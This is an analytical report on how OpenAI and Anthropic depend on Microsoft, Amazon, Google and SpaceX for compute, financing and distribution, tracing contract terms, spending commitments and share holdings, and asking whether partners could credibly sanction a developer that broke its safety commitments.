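# Mutual dependence between frontier AI developers and their cloud and distribution partners

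## What AI developers and cloud companies supply to each other

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable models of their day. Both rent most of the computers they use to train and run their models, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud businesses rent out space and machines in their data centres. These three companies also hold or have promised to buy shares in one or both developers, sell the developers' models to their own customers, and build rival models. A partner is a company that supplies a developer with computing power, sells its models, or does both.

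### Computing power, money and customers

Training a large model means processing an enormous quantity of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running at once for weeks or months, with very fast links between them because they constantly exchange results. Running the finished model also takes chips, for as long as the model is in use. Answering a user's question occupies some of them for seconds, while a model working alone on a software project may occupy them for hours.

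A data center for frontier AI needs land, cooling, as much electricity as a town, and chips that every competitor also wants. Building one takes years. The big cloud companies already had such sites, as well as older businesses whose profits could pay for more. Young AI research companies had neither, so they rented computing capacity from the cloud companies. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 55 percent of a revenue of $16.3 billion, or about $9 billion.

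Developers have to book capacity on this scale well ahead, and the supplier usually wants a minimum spending commitment in return, which is a promise to pay at least a set sum whether or not the developer uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported from the company's prospectus that by early November 2026 Anthropic had promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a supplier that withheld capacity would not be paid for it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's bills are fixed but its customers can leave at any time.

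Access to a cloud company's customers is valuable to a developer, partly because large companies tend to buy software through a cloud supplier they already use. Each of the big cloud companies runs a marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where customers can choose a developer's model and pay for it through their existing account. A partner may also hold a licence to build the developer's models into its own products, as Microsoft does with the assistant in its office software. Some contracts add a revenue share, in which one party pays the other a fixed percentage of its sales, as OpenAI does with Microsoft.

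The partners also invest in the developers, and much of that money comes back as payment for computing. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by early 2026, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its holding. Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and the rest of its holding, as of April 2026, was in notes that can convert into shares. So if Amazon wanted to put pressure on Anthropic, it would have to do so mainly as a supplier, a distributor or a source of further money.

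Information also passes between the companies. A cloud company that hosts a developer sees how much capacity the developer wants and when, and sometimes learns a good deal about its methods. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, studied these partnerships, one cloud company described what it learned as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". All three cloud companies in the study were developing their own models at the time. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also allows Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, without OpenAI.

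### The three original pairs

The trade began in three pairs:

- Microsoft and OpenAI: Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026); the two changed their terms in October 2025 so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business, and again on April 27, 2026, when they gave up exclusivity.
- Amazon and Anthropic: Amazon first invested in 2023, and in the spring of 2026 it added $5 billion and a commitment of up to $20 billion more.
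- Google and Anthropic: the partnership was in place by January 2024, when the FTC opened its study, and in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion of new money.

Investment across the three pairs totaled a little over $20 billion when the FTC published its findings in January 2025. In April 2026, Google alone promised about twice that amount.

Microsoft and Amazon have since moved to invest in each other's AI partners. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and now sells Claude as well as OpenAI's models. Amazon has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI (2026) still calls Microsoft its primary cloud partner, but it may now serve its products through any cloud. If a cloud company and a developer fell out, the company could therefore offer another developer's models and the developer could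 use other clouds. This makes a break easier for both to survive, though it isn't obvious which of them gains more.

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's side of these dealings dates from the autumn of 2026, when the company published a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, revised that prospectus.

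### Safety breaches, and four ways to drop a developer

Anthropic publishes a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI publishes one called the Preparedness Framework. In each, the company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the safeguards it will put in place if a model has them, and what it will do if the safeguards are not ready.

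A safety breach is a developer's failure to do what its safety framework or other public safety commitments say it will do. Releasing a model before finishing the promised tests would be a breach, even if no one was harmed. A model can also cause harm without a breach, if its developer took every step it had promised. A breach need not be illegal. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so a company that loosens a rule before acting on the looser version has arguably not committed a breach.

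To "drop" a developer after a breach could mean any of four things:

1. The partner stops supplying computing power. The developer then cannot train new models on that partner's machines and, unless it has room elsewhere, cannot serve all its existing customers.
2. The partner stops reselling the models and takes them out of its marketplace. The models go on running, and customers can still buy from the developer directly, though some won't bother.
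3. The partner stops using the models in its own products and puts a rival's, or its own, in their place.
4. The partner refuses new financing. The developer loses nothing it already has, and feels the refusal when it next needs cash for chips.

A partner can withdraw one of these four without withdrawing the others. Microsoft could remove Claude from its office software and still rent data centres to Anthropic. Financing is the easiest to imagine stopping, because so much of it is still to come. Of the $40 billion that Google promised Anthropic, $30 billion depends on milestones, although how freely Google could withhold it depends on the contract. A partner can also impose a partial sanction without withdrawing any of the four, such as delaying the launch of a new model on its cloud, offering no capacity beyond what it already owes, or making a competitor's model the default.

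### What makes a threat credible

A threat to do any of this restrains a developer only if the developer believes it. The standard account comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling's book on bargaining and deterrence (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960). Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. In the first, the speaker only announces what he would do anyway, as when a shop says it will match a competitor's price cut. In the second, the speaker announces an act that would hurt him too, and that he would rather not perform once the threat had failed. Schelling's examples are ramming a car that won't give way and calling a costly strike over a few cents of wages. He argued that the second kind has no effect unless the threatener can show that he would still have a reason to act after the threat failed. A credible threat is therefore one that the threatener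 would still find worth carrying out after the other side had defied it.

To judge whether Amazon's threat to break with Anthropic is credible, one has to ask what Amazon would gain by carrying it out. Knowing which company would suffer more from a break does not settle this. Schelling remarked that a threat to smash someone's old car with one's own new one may work if the other driver believes it.

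A partner seems to gain little by cutting off a developer after a breach. Doing so does not undo the breach, and the partner loses rent, resale income and perhaps part of the value of its shares. The cutoff may have some benefits, such as reducing the partner's exposure to lawsuits or public anger. Schelling's answer was that a party that expects more dealings with the same opponent, or with others who are watching, may accept a loss now to build a reputation that makes its next threat believable. Cloud companies have continuing dealings with developers, so they could do the same.

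He required the limit that triggers the punishment to be precise and visible, a condition that safety frameworks meet poorly. If the limit leaves room for judgment, both sides will want to conclude that nobody crossed it. Frameworks leave plenty of room, for instance over whether safeguards are good enough, and a partner that would lose money by finding a breach has a strong incentive to accept the developer's judgment.

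Schelling also described how to make a painful threat more believable by dividing it into smaller ones. A government that gives foreign aid will seldom persuade anyone that it would end the aid altogether, because that would hurt both countries too much. It can persuade them that each small misuse of funds will bring a small reduction, and it can prove this the first few times without losing much. Similarly, a partial sanction such as delaying a launch is a more believable threat than dropping a developer, because a partner could plausibly carry it out. It is much less certain that a delay would be enough to change the developer's conduct.

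### Dependence and power

How much a developer would give up to avoid a break depends on how badly it needs the partner. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. The dependence of A on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide or help it to get, and falls as those things become available elsewhere, with the cost of going elsewhere included in the sum. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Emerson then set the two equal:

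Pab = Dba

One company's power over another is the other's dependence on it. By this definition, Amazon has power over Anthropic to the extent that Anthropic needs Amazon's chips, money and customers and couldn't replace them through Google, Microsoft or others at a bearable price. Anthropic also has power over Amazon to the extent that Amazon needs Claude.

Emerson treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one party demands something the other does not want to do. If there is no record of punishments, partners may have no power, or they may never have made such a demand. Emerson also expected unequal relationships to change because the weaker party looks for ways out, and he listed cultivating other sources as one of them. OpenAI's move from using only Microsoft's cloud to using several providers looks like an example.

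Emerson measured the advantage of one side by subtraction and the closeness of the relation by an average. Later writers on organisations often ran the two together under the name of interdependence, until Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) pulled them apart again. Mutual dependence, in their terms, is how much the two parties need each other in total, and power imbalance is the difference between their needs. Drees and Heugens, in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, put it as a sum and a differential. The two can move separately, as these invented scores show, on a scale from 0 (no need at all) to 10 (cannot do without):

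| Situation | Developer's dependence on partner | Partner's dependence on developer | Mutual dependence (sum) | Power imbalance (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Developer finds a second cloud; partner builds products on its models | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Both sign larger contracts and build around each other | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

The second row has the same total as the first, but the partner has lost its whole advantage. In the third row, the partner has the same advantage as in the first, but a break would harm each side more. The partner is still the stronger party there and could win large concessions from a developer that believed its threats, but it would also lose more by carrying them out.

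Mutual dependence and power imbalance have different effects in other industries. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000 and found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, attributed the second result to the stronger firm's reluctance to give up its advantage. Gulati and Sytch (2007) surveyed two American car makers' dealings with their suppliers and found that purchasing went better for the car maker where the two sides needed each other more, partly because they shared better information and did more of the work jointly. The car maker's results were worse where it had more power than the supplier. They argued that firms in close relations have a higher stake in keeping things smooth. Neither study looked at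 punishment for broken promises, and the car industry differs from AI, but a high stake in smooth relations would make a cloud company slow to act on a safety breach.

People disagree about whether the partners of OpenAI and Anthropic could credibly threaten to drop a developer that broke its safety promises. Some think they could, because the developers need chips, cash and customers on a scale that only a handful of companies can provide. Others think the partners have tied too much of their own revenue, share value and product line to the developers to carry out such a threat. A third view is that partners do have the leverage but would instead use it against a developer whose caution delayed a model they wanted to sell.

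## The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have not published their contract in full. Their joint announcements set out the main terms, and Microsoft's securities filings give some of the dollar amounts. In 2019 OpenAI could use only Microsoft's cloud, but since April 2026 it has been free to sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in stages, usually getting something in return.

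### Exclusive hosting, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 made Azure, its cloud service, OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In January 2023 the two companies announced a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, its own products such as ChatGPT, and its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers back, usually for a charge that rises with use. A bank that builds a customer-service program on an OpenAI model uses the API, while an employee who opens ChatGPT in a browser does not. According to Microsoft's annual report, its funding commitments eventually totaled $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 30, 2026.

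In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, and it was the only cloud company that could sell them. Businesses that wanted to use the models in their software could buy access from OpenAI or Microsoft, but the requests ran on Azure either way. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20 percent according to press reports, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

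Microsoft's rights covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an unusual limit. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, whose founders had wanted to keep the most powerful technology out of purely commercial hands. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and declaring that it had could, at least on paper, have ended Microsoft's claim to all later models.

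By the start of 2025, OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build for it. That January, Microsoft went from being OpenAI's exclusive supplier to having a right of first refusal. When OpenAI needed new capacity, it had to offer the business to Microsoft first and could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure.

### The agreement of October 2025

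The contract changed again because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, depended on the conversion. Microsoft could hold up the conversion, which gave it a strong bargaining position.

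Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was roughly 27 percent, valued at about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). It would have been 32.5 percent without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI also promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy computing capacity from other companies without first offering Microsoft the contract. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

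#### The expert panel

The October agreement took the final decision about AGI away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. A good deal of money hung on the verdict. If the panel agreed with OpenAI:

- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure would lose its exclusive hold on the API.
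- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if it had not already lost it by then.

OpenAI thus had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, so neither would have wanted the other to be the judge. The announcement did not define AGI, list the panel's members or describe how they would be chosen. The panel might well have had to decide whether a system was AGI when it did most office work better than people but failed at simple physical tasks, with many billions of dollars depending on the decision.

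The stakes were lower than before, though. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have lost its claim to any technology OpenAI developed after AGI. Under the new ones, it would keep the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define.

#### Research IP and everything else

The agreement divided OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two categories. One, research IP, covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, as well as models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft's right to research IP would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

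The remaining IP includes most of what a company would need to run a finished model. OpenAI's list covers the model's architecture (the design of the network), its weights (the numbers the network learned in training), inference code (the software that produces answers), fine-tuning code (used to train a finished model further for a particular purpose), and IP related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept all of these rights. The only exclusion was consumer hardware, because OpenAI planned to make its own devices.

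Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods expires sooner than its right to the model weights and inference code, which would matter if the two companies had a serious dispute. If the licence survived, Microsoft could use the weights and inference code to keep running an existing OpenAI model in its office software without OpenAI's help. Producing the next model would be much harder once its right to the research methods had expired.

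The agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use for its models if it used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached. OpenAI described the cap as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so it was unlikely to restrict Microsoft soon.

#### What had to stay on Azure

OpenAI could now develop products jointly with other companies. Joint API products had to run on Azure, but other joint products could run on any cloud. Amazon could therefore have hosted a finished application it made with OpenAI, but it could not have sold developers direct access to OpenAI's models the way it sold access to Claude. The API was the part of the business that mattered most to cloud companies, because customers that build software on a model tend to keep their data and other programs on the same cloud.

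OpenAI won two exceptions. It could offer the API to US government national security customers on any cloud, and it could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on any machine, if the models met certain capability criteria.

### Amazon's investment and the threat of a lawsuit

The distinction between API products and other products lasted about six months. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion immediately and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to expand its existing contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years and to use a large quantity of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

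Amazon also wanted a product to sell, so Amazon and OpenAI planned a service on Amazon's Bedrock marketplace that would let customers run agents built on OpenAI's models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, and the service would keep track of what the agent had done, which files it had opened and what it was allowed to access. An ordinary API request, by contrast, is "stateless", meaning that the model keeps nothing between requests. Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly on the same day that Azure would remain the only cloud for stateless requests to OpenAI's models, including any that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon.

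This did not clearly settle the matter, because an agent that remembers its earlier steps still has to call the model at each new one. A customer's software would send requests to Amazon and receive OpenAI's answers, much as it would through an API. In March, the press, citing unnamed people, reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI on the ground that the service would break Azure's exclusivity.

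Suing OpenAI would have been awkward for Microsoft, which owned about a quarter of the company and had it as one of its largest customers. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a lawsuit over who could sell its main product would have alarmed investors. But if Microsoft did threaten to sue, the threat was fairly credible in Schelling's sense, because Microsoft stood to gain by carrying it out. Winning would have protected sales that it would otherwise have lost to Amazon. A partner that cut off a developer over a safety breach would not recover any sales by doing so.

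### The amendment of April 27, 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract, which removed the grounds for a lawsuit. OpenAI can now serve all its products, including the API, to customers on any cloud. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud, so the amendment partly authorized something that was under way.

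Azure kept two advantages. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", though the announcement did not guarantee Azure any minimum share of OpenAI's business. OpenAI must also launch its products on Azure before it offers them on other clouds, which OpenAI says applies "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this lets a product skip Azure only if Microsoft lacks a technical feature the product needs and also decides not to add it. Foley read the clause more loosely, as applying if Microsoft is either unable or unwilling to support those capabilities. Under that reading, Microsoft could release OpenAI from the obligation simply by refusing. The companies did not announce how long Azure's head start lasts, which affects how much it is worth to Microsoft.

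Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to Amazon or anyone else. The announcement did not mention research IP. Microsoft may have kept its access to that IP on the October terms, or the companies may have changed those terms privately.

Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, but only up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, so OpenAI can't end them by reaching AGI. Since Azure's exclusivity has also ended, a verdict from the expert panel would now, at most, end Microsoft's access to research IP a few years early.

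The companies did not announce the size of the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) said that The Information, a technology news site, got the $38 billion figure from one person who knew of the arrangement. Reuters could not verify it. If Microsoft's share is 20% of OpenAI's sales, as the press has reported, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales. *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note from the financial data company PitchBook, estimated that this would happen around 2028. The analysts thought that without the cap, OpenAI could not bring in more cash than it spends before its infrastructure bills peak.

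Until OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft receives about 20 cents of every dollar OpenAI earns, if the reported percentage is right, wherever the customer bought the product. After that, Microsoft will profit from OpenAI's growth only as a shareholder, a supplier of computing and a seller of the models. It would then have somewhat less reason to worry about a sanction that cut OpenAI's sales, such as a delayed launch.

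The main terms at each stage were as follows:

| | 2019 and 2023 investments | October 28, 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies OpenAI's computing power | Azure only; from January 2025, others if Microsoft declined | Any supplier, with a further $250 billion promised to Azure | Any supplier, with Azure as "primary" partner |
| Who can host and sell the models | OpenAI and Microsoft, on Azure | API products on Azure only, apart from US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
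| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, for technology short of AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032; research IP until AGI or through 2030 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
| What OpenAI pays Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same share until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| What Microsoft pays OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | The same | Nothing |

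OpenAI gained more freedom at every stage. In October 2025, Microsoft used its strong position to obtain shares, a long licence and a very large order. None of the announced terms of either agreement makes supply, sales or payment conditional on OpenAI following its Preparedness Framework.

### How much money is involved now

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, or about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft earned from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licences plus Surface devices. Revenue from OpenAI is growing quickly. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, or about 7 percent of its revenue. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounts for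 more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*.

On June 30, 2026, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for things Microsoft had already supplied or earned, equal to about three months of the year's revenue from OpenAI. Large customers commonly pay some weeks in arrears, so the debt is not by itself a sign of trouble. But if Microsoft stopped serving OpenAI, it would be owed a large sum at that point.

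Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25 percent by the end of June, as OpenAI issued shares to new investors. At the $852 billion valuation that PitchBook cited, the stake would be worth about $213 billion on paper. Microsoft's accounts show far less because it uses the equity method, under which an investor records its share of the other company's profits and losses and ignores changes in the market price of the shares. Its investments in OpenAI produced a net loss of $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025 and a net gain of $6.5 billion the following year. Most of that gain came from the October restructuring, and little from OpenAI's trading. A fall in OpenAI's value after a public quarrel would therefore hurt Microsoft's shareholders long before it showed fully in Microsoft's reported profit.

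Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* gave a commercial backlog, meaning contracted revenue for services not yet delivered, of $392 billion at the end of September 2025. Three months later, after OpenAI had placed its $250 billion order, Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of that, or roughly $281 billion, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI is weighing heavily on Azure*.

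OpenAI's share of the backlog has probably fallen since. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the backlog had reached $678 billion at the end of June, up 84 percent in a year, and that it had grown 25 percent excluding OpenAI. The backlog a year earlier was $368 billion. Even if other customers had accounted for all of that, their part would have grown to only $460 billion, which leaves at least $218 billion, or 32 percent, for OpenAI. If OpenAI's part had stayed at its December level of $281 billion, its share would be 41 percent. The true figure is likely between the two, because Microsoft attributed all of the growth in the latest quarter to customers other than the companies that build frontier models.

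OpenAI accounts for a growing share of Microsoft's current sales but a shrinking share of its contracted future sales. Both trends follow from a very large order that Microsoft is now beginning to fill. At the September quarter's pace of $10 billion, filling the $250 billion order would take a little over six years, and somewhat longer in practice because the $10 billion also includes revenue share.

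OpenAI can use any cloud, but only to the extent that other providers have spare capacity, and it still relies heavily on Microsoft. In a prospectus-like document for investors, it listed its ties to Microsoft as a business risk and described Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*.

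## Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX

Anthropic had to describe its most important contracts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, amended it on November 2, 10 and 17, and filed the final prospectus on November 19. Some amounts changed between versions. Outsiders now know much more about Anthropic's contract terms than about OpenAI's.

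Anthropic has committed to spend at least $278.5 billion in total on computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it may spend up to $120.5 billion more with SpaceX. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's shares but cannot vote them. Cloud marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

### Minimum spending commitments

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year |
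|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything |

Anthropic's contractual minimum with Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose by $6.8 billion a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its minimum with Microsoft was $44.9 billion in the November 2 amendment and $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

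Anthropic owes the three minimums "regardless of actual usage". If it bought only $100 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would have to pay Amazon the remaining $10 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner found that the Google contract works the same way. Anthropic would still owe the money if it paused a model for safety reasons, and it can leave these contracts early only in narrow circumstances.

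These sums are enormous for Anthropic but modest for the cloud companies. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) divided the yearly value of each contract by the supplier's total revenue and got 4.1 percent for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. By comparison, OpenAI brought in about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter. Judged by computing revenue alone, losing Anthropic would hurt any of the three less than losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft. But computing is only part of what they earn from Anthropic, and Anthropic may well spend more than the contract minimums.

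Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and roughly half of the total is due before the end of 2030. The four suppliers in the table account for about 44 percent of the total. Much of the rest is for equipment that Anthropic itself leases, including $161.2 billion in leases from the chip company Broadcom, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

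Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031. It left that estimate out of the total because the amount depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and other conditions. Google is one of several companies that will supply the capacity.

### The SpaceX capacity

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has an AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and runs very large data centres. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips in two of them, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

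Three months at that rate would cost $9.3 billion. Sean reported that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX is therefore likely to be one of Anthropic's largest suppliers in 2027, and possibly the largest, although Anthropic's main contracts with the cloud companies last much longer.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum. Either company can cancel after an initial period that ends in early 2027, and Musk has said that SpaceX kept a right to take the computing back. This contract may matter most to Anthropic's computing supply next year, but it is also one of the easiest to end. SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors put the contract's yearly value at 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue, a far higher share than for any of the three cloud companies.

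Anthropic would find it expensive to replace a large supplier quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Largely for that reason, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It rented this capacity because demand was growing. If a partner cut Anthropic off, it would have to look for replacement capacity in the same short-term market, and would probably need much more of it.

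### Financing that Amazon and Google still control

Amazon and Google have each promised Anthropic money that it has not yet received. The conditions differ.

Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Google can defer part of this additional money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target. Anthropic told investors that it had always exceeded such targets. Other conditions concern Anthropic's computing contracts with third parties.

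Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, and any purchase would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. Google used the option in full. As Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Anthropic therefore got $10 billion at once, without having to meet the conditions, and only $10 billion of the later financing remains.

Amazon will invest the remaining $15 billion it promised Anthropic in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity under the companies' commercial contracts. In April, Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most of this capacity has yet to arrive, since Amazon expected to have nearly one gigawatt of its newer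 Trainium chips running by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Because Amazon builds the capacity, a delay on its side might also hold up its investment.

Anthropic published the financing agreements as exhibits to the prospectus but blacked out the revenue targets and the units of capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Investors can see what kind of event releases the money but not how close Anthropic is to the next one. The conditions analysts have described concern revenue and computing, not Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

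Amazon and Google could still withhold up to $25 billion between them if Anthropic did not meet the conditions. That would have been a serious threat a year or two earlier. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the November share sale. Together these come to almost $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since September, so the partners' remaining money is useful but no longer essential. Refusing new financing has probably lost more force against Anthropic than the other three ways to drop a developer.

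### Shares without votes

Anthropic went public at $83 a share. In a separate sale that closed on November 20, Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought $26.0 billion of stock at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, and Microsoft $1 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an affiliate of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC bought the rest.

All these buyers received Class N shares, as Amazon and Google had for their earlier investments. A Class N share has the same claim on profits as an ordinary share but carries no vote, except where the law requires one. If the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, it generally becomes an ordinary voting share. Amazon therefore cannot use its shares to vote against Anthropic's management, but it could sell them to buyers who would be able to vote.

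Even with voting rights, a cloud partner would have trouble taking control of Anthropic. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote through a special share owned by their own company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four directors.

Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, the second day of trading. At that price, the two largest partner holdings were worth:

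| | Shares held | Share of the company | Value at $88.91 | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | About 14.5% | $172 billion | About $18 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | About 13.3% | $158 billion | About $33 billion |

The percentages are slightly lower than the 14.6 and 13.4 percent in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), because the banks running the sale later used their right to buy extra shares from Anthropic.

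The contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent. Each investor can waive its own cap, which suggests that the caps exist at least partly for the investors' benefit, perhaps to avoid accounting or competition rules that apply to larger stakes. Amazon's 14.5 percent stake is above 12 percent, but the cap probably applies to a larger share count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon holds less than 11 percent of the widest such count, about 18.1 billion shares.

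The cap matters because Amazon has a claim to many more shares. Its early loans to Anthropic, with $6.2 billion outstanding, convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Only 293 million of those shares could be issued at the offering without exceeding the cap, which Amazon chose not to waive. The remaining loans will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. If all of them converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic. At the November 20 price, the unconverted loans would become another $138 billion of shares.

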